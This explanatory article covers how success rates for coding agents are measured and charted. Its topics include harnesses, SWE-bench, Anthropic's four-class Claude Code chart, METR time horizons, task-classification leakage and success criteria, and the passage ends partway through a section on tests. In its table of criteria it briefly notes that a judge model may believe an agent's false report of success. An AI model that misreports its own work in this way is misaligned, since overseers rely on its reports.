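# Task-completion charts for coding agents and how to read a sudden jump

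## Coding agents and how their work is scored

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and acts on the results until it judges the task done. Programmers use these agents to fix bugs, add features and investigate failures, and may leave them to work alone for minutes or hours. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples.

People usually judge coding agents by the share of tasks they complete. That share can be given as a single number or split into classes such as "routine" and "open-ended". A task-class chart shows the split, with one line or bar per class. Occasionally a new model raises one line sharply while the others barely move. Readers can easily take this as a sign that AI in general has made a similar jump, which is only sometimes true. To tell when it is, it helps to start with what an agent does during a single task.

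### One bug report, start to finish

Anthropic's developer documentation gives the example of a user who types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a source file. The model can only write text, so it cannot read or edit the file directly, but some of that text can be a request to use a tool. A program around the model carries out the request and returns the result. One round of this is called a turn.

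In the first turn the model sends a tool request to run the project's tests, and three fail. Next it opens auth.ts and its test file. In the third turn it edits auth.ts and reruns the tests, and the three failing tests now pass. Then it writes a short message reporting the fix. The loop ends because this message contains no tool request.

If one test had still failed, the agent would have sent the error back to the model for another attempt. A bigger job, such as reorganising the login code and updating its tests, can take dozens of tool calls. The user can cap the number of turns or the money spent. With a cap of two turns, the agent in the example would have stopped before it edited anything, so a failure may be due to the cap as much as to the model.

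The closing message is only a claim. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide for engineers, distinguishes the record of what an agent did from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Scoring a coding agent means checking the outcome, or at least making a good guess at it.

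A session is one continuous piece of work between a user and a coding agent. The user can interrupt it, correct the agent halfway through or come back to it later, so a session can include much more than one request and one answer. In Claude Code, a new session starts without the conversation history of earlier ones, according to Anthropic's user guide.

### The model and its harness

The program that ran the tests and passed back the output is the harness, the software around the model (tools, prompts, memory, limits) that turns it into an agent. Claude Code is a harness. Some writers call a harness a "scaffold". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* repeats a formula common among developers, "Agent = Model + Harness".

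The harness also controls how much of the conversation the model sees. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session reaches that limit, Claude Code replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. Detailed instructions from early on can get lost. An agent may ignore a requirement from the first message because the summary left it out, even if the model is good.

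So a success rate always describes one model running in one harness. How much the harness matters is less settled. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many such tests, considers it the biggest single influence on results. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 bug-fixing problems, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

Two studies from 2026 found smaller differences between harnesses. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. The same model's pass rate differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, and chance could explain most of those gaps. However, one harness used about forty times as much text per solved task as another. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran each model in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The gap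 between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling.

Inkling was also the weakest of the three models. The other two already solved about 96% of the tasks in any harness, so a better one could add little. This may be part of why Epoch AI saw larger effects with older models. It can't fully explain the difference, because the models that Vats and Golev tested solved only half the tasks or fewer, but 50 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Changing the harness can add anything from nothing to around fifteen points, and the only way to find out how much is to test it.

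Epoch AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, reports that the organisation substantially upgraded its harness in February 2026 and reran the key models, and that their scores rose significantly. A line joining the old results to the new ones would have shown a jump even though the models had not changed. Epoch AI's default chart leaves out the old results.

Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. Dan and colleagues ran most of the Claude models in Claude Code and the GPT models in Codex, and nearly all the others in a minimal harness called mini-swe-agent. They therefore report each score for a "system", meaning the model, its harness and its reasoning effort setting.

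### The same tasks for every model

The older way to measure completion is a fixed benchmark, a set of tasks and scoring rules that stays the same for every model tested. The standard example for coding is *SWE-bench*. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, in 12 popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They selected accepted changes that resolved a reported issue and also touched the project's tests. Then they ran those tests with and without each fix, and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 problems.

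For each problem, the model receives the issue as a user wrote it, averaging 195 words, and the code as it stood before the fix, averaging 438,000 lines. It has to return a patch, which is a list of edits. The engineers' own fixes average about 33 lines in one or two files, so a large part of the work is finding the right place to edit. The testers apply the patch and run the project's tests. At least one test that failed before the engineers' fix checks whether the bug is gone, and dozens more usually check that everything else still works. The issue counts as resolved if all these tests pass, even if the patch looks nothing like the engineers' fix.

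The success rate is the share of attempts that meet the stated criterion, here the share of issues resolved. An agent may fix a bug in one run and fail to fix it in the next, so testers often run the whole set several times and average the results. Epoch AI describes scores on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, as success rates averaged over several runs.

Differences between success rates are measured in percentage points. A rise from 40% to 60% is 20 percentage points, but it is also a 50% relative increase, and a headline writer can use either figure.

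In 2023 the best model on SWE-bench, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues using files picked out by a simple search. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it the files that the real fix had edited, it resolved 4.8% of the same issues. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people have screened for solvability, Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, traces the score from 49% in October 2024 to 97% in July 2026. The series mixes companies' own figures with independent ones, so the harness varied, though hardly enough to account for a 48-point rise. Epoch AI estimates that most of these problems would take an engineer less than an hour.

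A benchmark at 97% is saturated, meaning that scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates models. The practical maximum can be below 100%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on the automation of AI research, attributes this to ambiguous or unsolvable problems, and SWE-bench has contained some faulty ones. Near the maximum, large improvements look small. An agent that goes from 96% to 98% has halved its failures but gained only two points, whereas halving its failures from 50% would have added 25 points. The best system that Dan and colleagues tested failed 4 of 642 tasks, and they warn against reading small gaps among the leaders as differences in capability.

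### Whatever users bring

The other approach is to score real use with a live-session measure, which is the agent's success rate on the work people happened to give it. Anthropic's chart of Claude Code success on four types of task uses this kind of measure.

Scoring agents on live sessions is appealing because the sessions include vague requests, private code and users who change their minds. Few working programmers spend their day on old, neatly described bugs in public Python projects, and a benchmark that looks nothing like real work can give false confidence.

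They also lack the two things that make SWE-bench easy to interpret. The first is a set of tests written in advance. Users make up their own requests, so a person or another language model has to read the record afterwards and decide whether the agent succeeded. In its January guide, Anthropic lists noise and the lack of a reliable grading standard among the drawbacks of monitoring live systems.

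There is also no common set of tasks. A model released in November is scored on the work people give it then, while its successor is scored on work from the following spring. If the later model scores ten points higher, it may be better, or its tasks may have been easier. People may also give harder tasks to a new model they trust, in which case its success rate can stay flat even though the model is better.

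### What one average hides

Both kinds of measure can give one figure for all tasks or a separate figure for each task class. A task class is a group of tasks reported together because they share a difficulty, a length or a kind of work. The invented numbers below show why the breakdown is useful. They cover two models that each handle 1,000 sessions with the same mix of work.

| Task class | Sessions | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds |
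|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 600 | 540 (90%) | 510 (85%) |
| Substantial | 300 | 210 (70%) | 210 (70%) |
| Open-ended | 100 | 30 (30%) | 60 (60%) |
| All sessions | 1,000 | 780 (78%) | 780 (78%) |

Models A and B have the same overall success rate, but B succeeds twice as often on open-ended work and slightly less often on routine work. Routine sessions outnumber open-ended ones six to one, so B's 5-point loss on routine work cancels its 30-point gain on open-ended work. The comparison therefore depends on how the average is weighted. If each class counts equally, whatever its size, A scores 63% and B scores 72%.

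Real systems show a similar pattern. In the results of Dan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9% of the 642 tasks and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 94.9%, a gap of two points. On the 51 tasks set aside as hard, Astra solved 46 and Gemini 30, a gap of 31 points. Those tasks make up only 8% of the set, so the difference barely shows in the overall scores. The comparison calls for some caution because the two models ran in different harnesses. Dan and colleagues also chose the hard tasks partly by looking at which ones models failed, and if they used Gemini's failures, the selection itself accounts for some of the gap.

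Breaking the results down by class leaves fewer attempts in each class. If sessions succeed or fail independently, chance alone will typically push a rate measured on 100 sessions about 5 points away from its true value, compared with a little over 1 point for 1,000 sessions. In the invented example, the open-ended line would go up and down from model to model even if nothing real had changed, while the overall line would barely move.

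A fluctuation of that size would not attract attention. Suppose instead that several models in a row each raise the open-ended line by three or four points, and the next one raises it by 25. That is a step change, a rise between two successive models that is much larger than the rises before it. What has changed when one line rises this much at a single release?

When a score jumps on a fixed benchmark run in one harness, there are few likely causes: a better model, a lucky run in a class with few tasks, or test problems that were in the model's training data. A jump in live sessions has more possible causes, because the new model may have arrived in the same month as a new version of the harness, a different group of users, a different mix of work, or a more lenient judge.

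## Anthropic's chart of Claude Code success on four types of task

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* includes a chart of Claude Code's success rate on four classes of task. The data come from live sessions in which the company's own staff used Claude Code for their daily work. On the hardest class, the success rate rose from about a quarter to about three quarters in half a year.

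### Four lines and six labels

The chart is a line graph that plots success rate against time, from about September 2025 to May 2026, with one line each for trivial tasks, routine tasks, substantial tasks and open-ended problems. Six labels name Claude models, in this order: Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview with the note "internal access", Mythos Preview without the note, and Opus 4.7.

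Mythos Preview appears twice because Anthropic's staff had it before its wider release. This suggests that the labels mark dates, as the same two labels do on the essay's graph of code written per person. Each point therefore probably shows how sessions went in a certain period, and some of those sessions may have run on an older model than the one named on the nearest label. Anthropic doesn't say whether it separated the sessions by model.

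Anthropic defines only the hardest class, open-ended tasks, which are problems without a clear specification, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. The essay also describes how the work of Anthropic's employees changes with experience. A newcomer might get the request "The export button isn't working, please fix it," while someone more experienced might have to find out why a network slows down under heavy load. These examples illustrate the range of tasks, but Anthropic doesn't assign them to classes.

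A Claude model judges each session and counts it as a success only if the agent clearly succeeded at the user's tasks without requiring corrections. Suppose the agent repairs an export button, the user points out that it now exports the wrong file, and the agent fixes that too. The button now works, but on a literal reading of the rule the session is a failure.

In a note under the chart, Anthropic warns that changes in workloads can cause short-term fluctuations in the success rates. The note doesn't mention lasting changes in the work, which could affect a success rate for longer.

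### The size of the rises

Anthropic's text gives figures for only one line on the chart, the one for the most open-ended tasks. Claude succeeded on 76% of these in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, which implies a rate of about 26% in November 2025.

The figures for all four lines are for September 2025 and May 2026 and come from *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article in the newsletter of DeepLearning.AI, an online education company. The writers seem to have read every value except the 76% off the graph by eye, so those values are approximate.

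| Task class | September 2025 | May 2026 | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | under 80% | about 90% | more than 10 |
| Routine | about 65% | about 90% | about 25 |
| Substantial | under 40% | over 80% | more than 40 |
| Open-ended | under 20% | 76% | more than 56 |

Success rose the most on open-ended tasks, but it also rose by over 40 points on substantial tasks and about 25 on routine ones. Only the trivial line stayed fairly flat, and it had little room to rise. The gap between trivial and open-ended tasks shrank from roughly 60 points in September to about 14 in May.

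Anthropic had already released a little of what looks like the same data. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), its February study of how people use agents, reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the most challenging tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session among staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

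The researchers explain in a footnote that Claude sorted each internal session into one of four categories of complexity and decided whether the task had succeeded. This matches the June chart. Brian Calvert and Jun Shern Chan, who co-wrote the study, also collected data for the graphs in the June essay. Anthropic doesn't say that the two sets of figures belong to one series, but they very probably do.

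If so, the February result gives a rough idea of how fast the open-ended rate rose before the steep climb. Suppose the rate had reached 30% by December, a little above its November level. Doubling since August would mean it had risen from 15%, a gain of about 4 points a month. It was therefore already rising in 2025, but it rose about twice as fast from November to May, at about 8 points a month.

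The fall in interventions is weaker support than it looks because it partly measures the same thing as the success rate. Some interventions are corrections, and a session that needs a correction doesn't count as a success under the June rule.

### Which release moved the open-ended line?

A gain of 50 points in six months can happen without a sudden jump. Anthropic names Opus 4.5 as its best model in November 2025, and four more labels follow it on the chart. If the gain had been split equally among those four, the line would have climbed steeply but steadily, by 12 or 13 points at each label.

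Two outside descriptions of the chart suggest that the rise was less even. The Decoder's news article *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reproduces the chart with a caption describing a sharp jump on open-ended problems since early 2026. Two models fit that date. Opus 4.6 was out by mid-February, and Anthropic's researchers were using Mythos Preview by March.

*6/4*, the 4 June 2026 issue of the mtslive newsletter from an online technology show, links the gain to Mythos Preview, which it calls a major improvement in Claude's ability to handle open-ended problems. It gives no figure.

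Mythos Preview is therefore the most likely answer, but the evidence is one sentence in a newsletter's summary. Even if that answer is right, the rise could have come when staff first got the model or when Anthropic released it more widely. The timing matters because the first people to try a model may not use it for typical work.

Anthropic treats the gain on open-ended tasks as part of a broader trend and doesn't credit it to any one release. It says every capability it can measure has followed the same curve and none has levelled off yet. That account fits a steep but fairly steady climb at least as well as a single jump.

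### The crashing training jobs

Anthropic's example of an open-ended task is an incident on its own computing cluster. A routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one environment setting at a time, until it isolated an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates the same work would normally take two to three days.

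The task was open-ended because nobody had told Claude where to look or which method to use. Success was still easy to recognize, because the jobs would stop crashing. Other open-ended tasks may lack such a clear end point, and DeepLearning.AI describes open-ended problems as ones where the criteria for success are themselves unclear. Anthropic also chose the example, so it shows what Claude can do but not how often it succeeds.

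### "Claude writes code that works"

That sentence is Anthropic's conclusion from the chart, and there is a good case for it. The sessions are real work on systems that Anthropic depends on, so its engineers have good reason to object when the code fails. The success rule is strict, since a task that the agent completes only after one correction doesn't count as a success. Success rose on all four types of task. Anthropic also reports that its staff have corrected, redirected and taken over from Claude less and less for a year, including on the most complex work. If they gave Claude harder problems as they came to trust it, the chart understates the improvement.

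Even on this reading, about one in four open-ended sessions in May did not meet the rule. Anthropic also distinguishes code that works from code that another engineer can understand and build on, and the chart covers only the first. Anthropic reports that its staff don't fully agree about the second, though many think Claude's code is now roughly as good as human code. It also acknowledges that Claude is still much weaker than people at choosing which goals to pursue.

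Anthropic sells the product it is measuring, which is a reason to want more detail. DeepLearning.AI's article quotes Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, who saw "some marketing" in the essay as a whole, alongside "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

### What Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions the chart includes and gives no error bars, but this matters little for the overall rise. Even if November and May each had only 100 open-ended sessions, all independent, the margin of error on the 50-point gain would be about 12 points either way, so chance could not explain it.

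If there were 100 sessions before a release and 100 after it, a rise of 12 points would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true change could be zero. Without the session counts, a reader can be confident that the open-ended line rose a lot overall, but not that it rose at a particular release.

The chart also omits the size of each class. This matters little for May, when all four classes had success rates between 76% and about 90%, so the overall rate must lie in that range too. In September the classes ranged from under 20% to nearly 80%, so the overall rate could have been almost anywhere in between, and nobody outside Anthropic can work out how much the average session improved.

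The essay also doesn't include the instructions Claude followed when it sorted the sessions. A small change in those instructions could move sessions from "substantial" to "open-ended" and shift both lines. In the February study, Anthropic did publish the full prompt for one of its classifications, which rated the complexity of individual tool requests from customers' software.

Finally, the judge's accuracy is hard to assess because Anthropic doesn't report how often the Claude judge agrees with the engineers who were in the session, or whether the same model did the judging throughout. Anthropic is more careful with another test in the essay, in which Claude models suggested the next step in a research session. It says it used 129 moments from real sessions and checked the judge for bias on a separate set of 127.

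Anthropic documented a measure of this kind in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), published less than two weeks after the essay. The study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It counts a session as successful when the person achieved what they set out to do and there is verifiable evidence, such as passing tests or committed work. The June chart may use similar evidence, but its published rule doesn't require any.

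### After June 2026

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published an updated version of the chart by early November 2026. Its next internal figures, in September, used a different measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index rates Anthropic's research and development tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL4, called "leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude had reached that level on 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

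The method behind the index is better documented than the one behind the June chart. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It grouped the tasks under 542 headings, 378 of which were in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude judge assigned the levels.

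These figures can't extend the lines on the June chart, because they measure how much of the work Claude does, not how often it succeeds. Claude could lead a task and fail, or succeed in a session where an engineer directed every step.

In November METR, an outside nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had access to internal data and staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

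Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. He also said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of its AI progress "in the coming weeks".

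## How tasks are sorted into classes

To plot a success rate for "open-ended" work, someone must first decide which tasks count as open-ended. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that a language model classified the tasks for Anthropic's chart. The meaning of a rise in one class depends on how the classes were defined. Tasks are usually divided by how fully the request describes the work, how long a skilled person would need, or the kind of work involved.

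### By how much the request spells out

At one end of this scale, the user states the fix, for example "change the timeout from 30 to 60 seconds". In the middle, the user gives a goal and leaves the method to the agent. At the other end, the user has a problem but doesn't know what a solution would look like. Anthropic describes its engineers' careers in similar terms and adds a top level where no goal is given, such as "What should the team build next quarter?"

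A chart that sorts tasks by how fully they are specified shows how much direction people still have to give. If success rises on the least specified tasks, users can explain less when they hand over a problem, which saves them time on problems of any size.

The weakness is that vagueness has no unit of measurement, so a rater has to judge where each class begins and ends. For example, Anthropic counts the request about the broken export button as a task that somebody else has specified and the text about the crashing training jobs as open-ended, although both name a symptom and no cause. The crashes were harder because the cause could be in far more places, but the wording of the request doesn't reveal that.

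Anthropic's labels also mix two scales, so "open-ended" is not simply the next step up from "substantial". "Trivial", "routine" and "substantial" describe size or difficulty, while "open-ended" describes how much the user has specified. A week of work with exact instructions is presumably substantial, and a ten-minute puzzle with no instructions could be open-ended.

### By how long a person would take

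METR sorts tasks by how long they take a skilled human. Its main measure is the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) sets out the method.

The researchers first timed people doing the tasks. Most of these people were outside professionals with about five years' experience, who worked in the same computing environment as the agents and earned bonuses for finishing and for speed. The tasks ranged from picking the right file name, which takes three seconds, to speeding up a trading simulation, which takes eight hours, and a few were longer still. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that multiplies the times together and takes a root. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours,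 while the ordinary average is two and a half, so one very slow worker distorts the geometric mean less. For 21 tasks without usable timings, the researchers estimated the length.

Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a pass or a failure. Finally, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve for each model, with the chance of success on one axis and the logarithm of task length on the other. On a logarithmic scale every doubling is the same distance, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from four hours to eight. The equation of the curve is:

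p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. The fitting procedure chooses h and β for each model so that the curve matches that model's results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the equation simplifies to p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

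Take an invented model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1. The curve predicts these success rates:

| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate p, which METR (2026) writes as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. For the invented model, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of real models were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

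### What human time leaves out

Measuring tasks in human time puts models released years apart on one scale, in a unit anyone can understand, but the results are easy to misread. A two-hour time horizon means that the model succeeds half the time on work that would take a person two hours. It is not how long the model can work alone, as one of the method's main authors points out in a post for METR (2026) on its limitations, and the model usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

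METR estimates that 80% of single timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. With errors this large, a chart with one class for tasks under an hour and another for tasks of one to four hours would put many tasks in the wrong class.

A task's measured length also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that maintainers of METR's own code resolved a few real issues in it 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors did. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times better, so a time horizon describes the work of a capable newcomer more closely than the work of someone who knows the project.

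METR's suite has only about 230 tasks, and some lengths have few tasks. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours but on none that take two to four. Those failures pulled the fitted curve down, so the model's 50% horizon was 59 minutes. A chart with one bar per length band would have shown both results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

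The difficulty of tasks for AI may rise unevenly with the time they take humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of time. It found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises fairly evenly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On a chart that groups tasks by length, the lines for 5-minute and 20-minute tasks should lie close together and rise together.

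Task length also doesn't capture some of what makes open-ended work hard. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task was novel or its environment kept changing. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones, though they improved at a similar pace on messier and less messy tasks. Even the messy tasks had a scoring program, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge tends to make tasks less open-ended. Results from METR's suite therefore provide little evidence about problems where nobody knows in advance what would count as success.

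### Task length in everyday use

In live use, success rates also fall as tasks get longer, measured by the time a person would need. Anthropic (2026) examined a million records from businesses that used Claude through its programming interface in November 2025. The analysis appeared in the January report of its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude. Claude estimated from the records how long each task would take a person and judged whether the task had succeeded. The success rate was about 60% on tasks of less than an hour and about 45% on tasks of five hours or more. A straight line through the results crosses 50% at 3.5 hours.

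A million conversations in the Claude.ai chat app gave a much flatter line. If it continued beyond the data, it would reach 50% at about 19 hours. Anthropic suggests this is because people in a conversation break a long job into steps and correct Claude along the way.

Even the business records show a gentler decline than METR's method usually does. The invented model in the table above would drop from 80% at half an hour to 29% at five hours. Part of the difference probably comes from averaging. Anthropic first averaged its records within types of task such as "modifying software to correct errors", which mix short jobs with long ones, and then averaged groups of those types to get each point on its graph. Errors in Claude's time estimates would also flatten the line.

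Users' choice of tasks could also make success rates fall less steeply as tasks get longer. If people don't give an agent the five-hour tasks they think are most hopeless, its success rate on long tasks looks better than it would on a random selection, as Anthropic points out.

### By kind of work

Anthropic used a third scheme in its June study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model read each transcript and chose whichever of nine work modes best described what the session was trying to accomplish. Anthropic reports the shares in groups:

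| Work modes | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Building something new | 25% |
| Fixing something broken | 26% |
| Testing code; directing other agents or automated pipelines | 5% |
| Operating software, such as deploying or monitoring it | 17% |
| Understanding an existing system; planning a change | 14% |
| Analysing data; writing documents and presentations | 13% |

Anthropic checked the labels against telemetry, the usage data that Claude Code records automatically. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code showed lines added or deleted. This check is useful because the line counts don't depend on a model's reading of the transcript. But it tests only whether code changed, so it wouldn't catch a classifier that confused bug fixes with new features. Human labels may not reveal that confusion either, since Anthropic considers some sessions too long and complex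 for people to label reliably.

Work modes show what people use an agent for and can reveal that it is better at writing tests than at repairing servers, but they don't measure difficulty, which can vary widely within one kind of work. PayPal engineers Manoharan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Task-to-Model Optimization for Enterprise LLM Coding Assistants* that the model GLM-5.2 passed every easy and medium task involving Git, the standard tool for tracking code changes, but only 47% of the difficult ones. A single chart line for all Git work would therefore move whenever the share of difficult tasks changed.

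One way to sort tasks is to divide each kind of work into easy, medium and difficult. This creates many small classes, and each should have at least 30 tasks before readers rely on its result. Even with 30 tasks, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way.

### Three awkward tasks

These schemes can classify the same task differently. One example is a one-line fix that takes two days to find, much like the debugging flag behind Anthropic's crashing jobs. Another is a long but mechanical migration, such as replacing a retired logging function in 400 files, which would take a person about 13 hours at two minutes a file. A third is a vague request with an obvious answer. A user writes "the signup page looks off, can you sort it out?", and the cause is a misspelled file name that anyone who opened the page's code would notice.

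| Task | By specification | By human time | By kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line fix, two days to find | Open-ended | About 16 hours | Fixing |
| Mechanical migration | Routine or substantial | About 13 hours | Probably building |
| Vague request, obvious answer | Open-ended or trivial | A few minutes | Fixing |

Sorting by human time puts the two-day hunt and the migration in the same class, although an agent can write a short script that does most of the migration in minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) makes the general point that some tasks take people extremely long and AI very little time, while others are quick for people and hard for AI. The success rate on "two-day tasks" could therefore rise because a larger share of them were migrations.

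Sorting by kind of work puts the hunt and the signup page in the same class and the migration in a different one. The migration doesn't fit any of the nine modes well, because it neither adds anything new nor repairs anything broken.

The signup page task is the hardest to classify by how well it is specified. The request is vague, which suggests that the task is open-ended. But Anthropic's definition also requires that the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, and here the user knows exactly how the page should look. A rater who sees only the request might choose "open-ended", while one who also sees the misspelled file name would choose "trivial".

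No single scheme separates all three tasks reliably. Combining human time with kind of work does, at the price of smaller classes.

### When the outcome decides the class

A rater who reads the whole transcript learns more about the task, but also sees how the work went. Fixing a signup page can look trivial if the agent found the fault at once, or open-ended if it spent an hour editing the wrong files. The task's class then depends partly on the outcome, so the success rate for that class no longer reliably measures how well the agent handles that kind of task.

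Suppose users bring 200 equally vague problems and the agent solves 100 of them, or 50%. A judge model reads the transcripts and labels 40 of the successes "routine" because they went so smoothly. The routine class gains 40 successes and no failures, and the success rate for the remaining open-ended sessions drops to 38% (60 of 160).

If a better model then solves 160 of 200 such problems, and the judge again moves 40% of the successes, the open-ended line shows 71%. The chart shows a gain of 33 points, compared with a real gain of 30. When the judge moves the same share of successes each time, it lowers the line more than it changes the rise. A change in that share distorts the chart more. If the company replaced the judge with one that ignored how smoothly the work went, the line for the original model would jump from 38% to 50% with no change in the agent.

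The opposite mistake is to classify a routine task as open-ended because the agent struggled with it. This adds failures to the open-ended class and lowers its success rate further. Leakage is therefore unlikely to explain a rate as high as the 76% Anthropic reported for May, but it could have distorted the size or timing of the rise.

In the other schemes, too, the agent's performance can affect how a task is classified. A session that sets out to build a feature but gets stuck repairing the agent's mistakes may be labelled "fixing". In the Economic Index, Claude might give a longer estimate of human time for a task because the record shows a struggle, which would make success seem to fall more with task length than it does. METR's task lengths come from people, so they don't depend on how any agent performed.

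Leakage can also enter through a summary of the session. *Our Own Jev* (2026) describes a session classifier that reads the first 200 characters of the opening request, the number of turns and errors, and whether the agent ran tests or committed code. A judge rating difficulty from that summary could easily attribute a high error count to a hard task, even though the agent may just be weak.

Manoharan and colleagues have a reasonable argument for grading difficulty from the full transcript, which is that easy and hard tasks can look alike in the opening prompt. They use the grades to build a benchmark on which every candidate model attempts the same tasks, so the labels stay the same from model to model. But on a live-session chart, each model's own performance would affect which of its tasks are labeled hard. They also require their judge to agree closely with human raters, but this doesn't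 rule out leakage, since people who read the same transcript can make the same mistake.

Assigning the class from the first request alone, before the agent has done anything, keeps the label from depending on the result. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) comes close to this. Its classifier receives the text of one user message and a list of 16 task types, but none of the agent's work. Only the opening message is fully safe, however, because a later one, such as "it's still broken", can reveal the agent's result.

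Hiding only the verdict from raters is a weaker protection. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark of features that agents build in stages, raters label how the agent worked before they see the hidden tests or test logs. They must still see the agent's actions because the labels describe them, but someone rating a task's difficulty would learn too much from those actions.

Labels based only on the user's first request are cruder. They would class the signup page as open-ended, and might class a two-day bug hunt as routine if the user described it briefly. A judge could label tasks more accurately by also looking at the size of the project, the files likely to be involved and any error logs the user attached, all of which exist before the agent starts.

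A company with stored transcripts can measure how much a session's outcome affects its label by having the same judge label each session twice, once from the request and once from the full record. Some sessions will change class simply because the full record contains more information. But if successes mostly move towards "routine" and failures towards "open-ended", the outcome is probably affecting the labels.

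## What counts as completing a task

Once a session has a class, someone still has to decide whether the agent succeeded. Changing the rule for that decision can move a line on the chart by tens of points, even if the model stays the same.

Suppose a user asks an agent to make an online shop accept dates typed as "3/4/26". The agent edits the code, the project's tests pass, and the agent reports that it is done. The user writes "thanks" and leaves. Most rules would count this as a success, but a maintainer, someone responsible for the project's code, might reject the change because the shop has European customers who read that date as 3 April, or because the project already has a function that does the same thing.

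| Criterion | Who or what decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | The project's test suite | It ignores untested behaviour and messy code |
| A judge model finds that the user got what they wanted | A language model that reads the session | It may believe a false report |
| The judgment has hard evidence behind it | The judge, plus a commit, passing tests or the user's confirmation | Some successes leave no trace |
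| A maintainer would merge the code | A person who knows the project | Reviewers are slow and disagree with each other |

### Passing the tests

Tests take few resources to run and usually give the same result every time, so fixed benchmarks rely on them. But they only check behaviour that somebody thought to test. OpenAI points out that tests taken from real pull requests can also be too strict and reject valid solutions.

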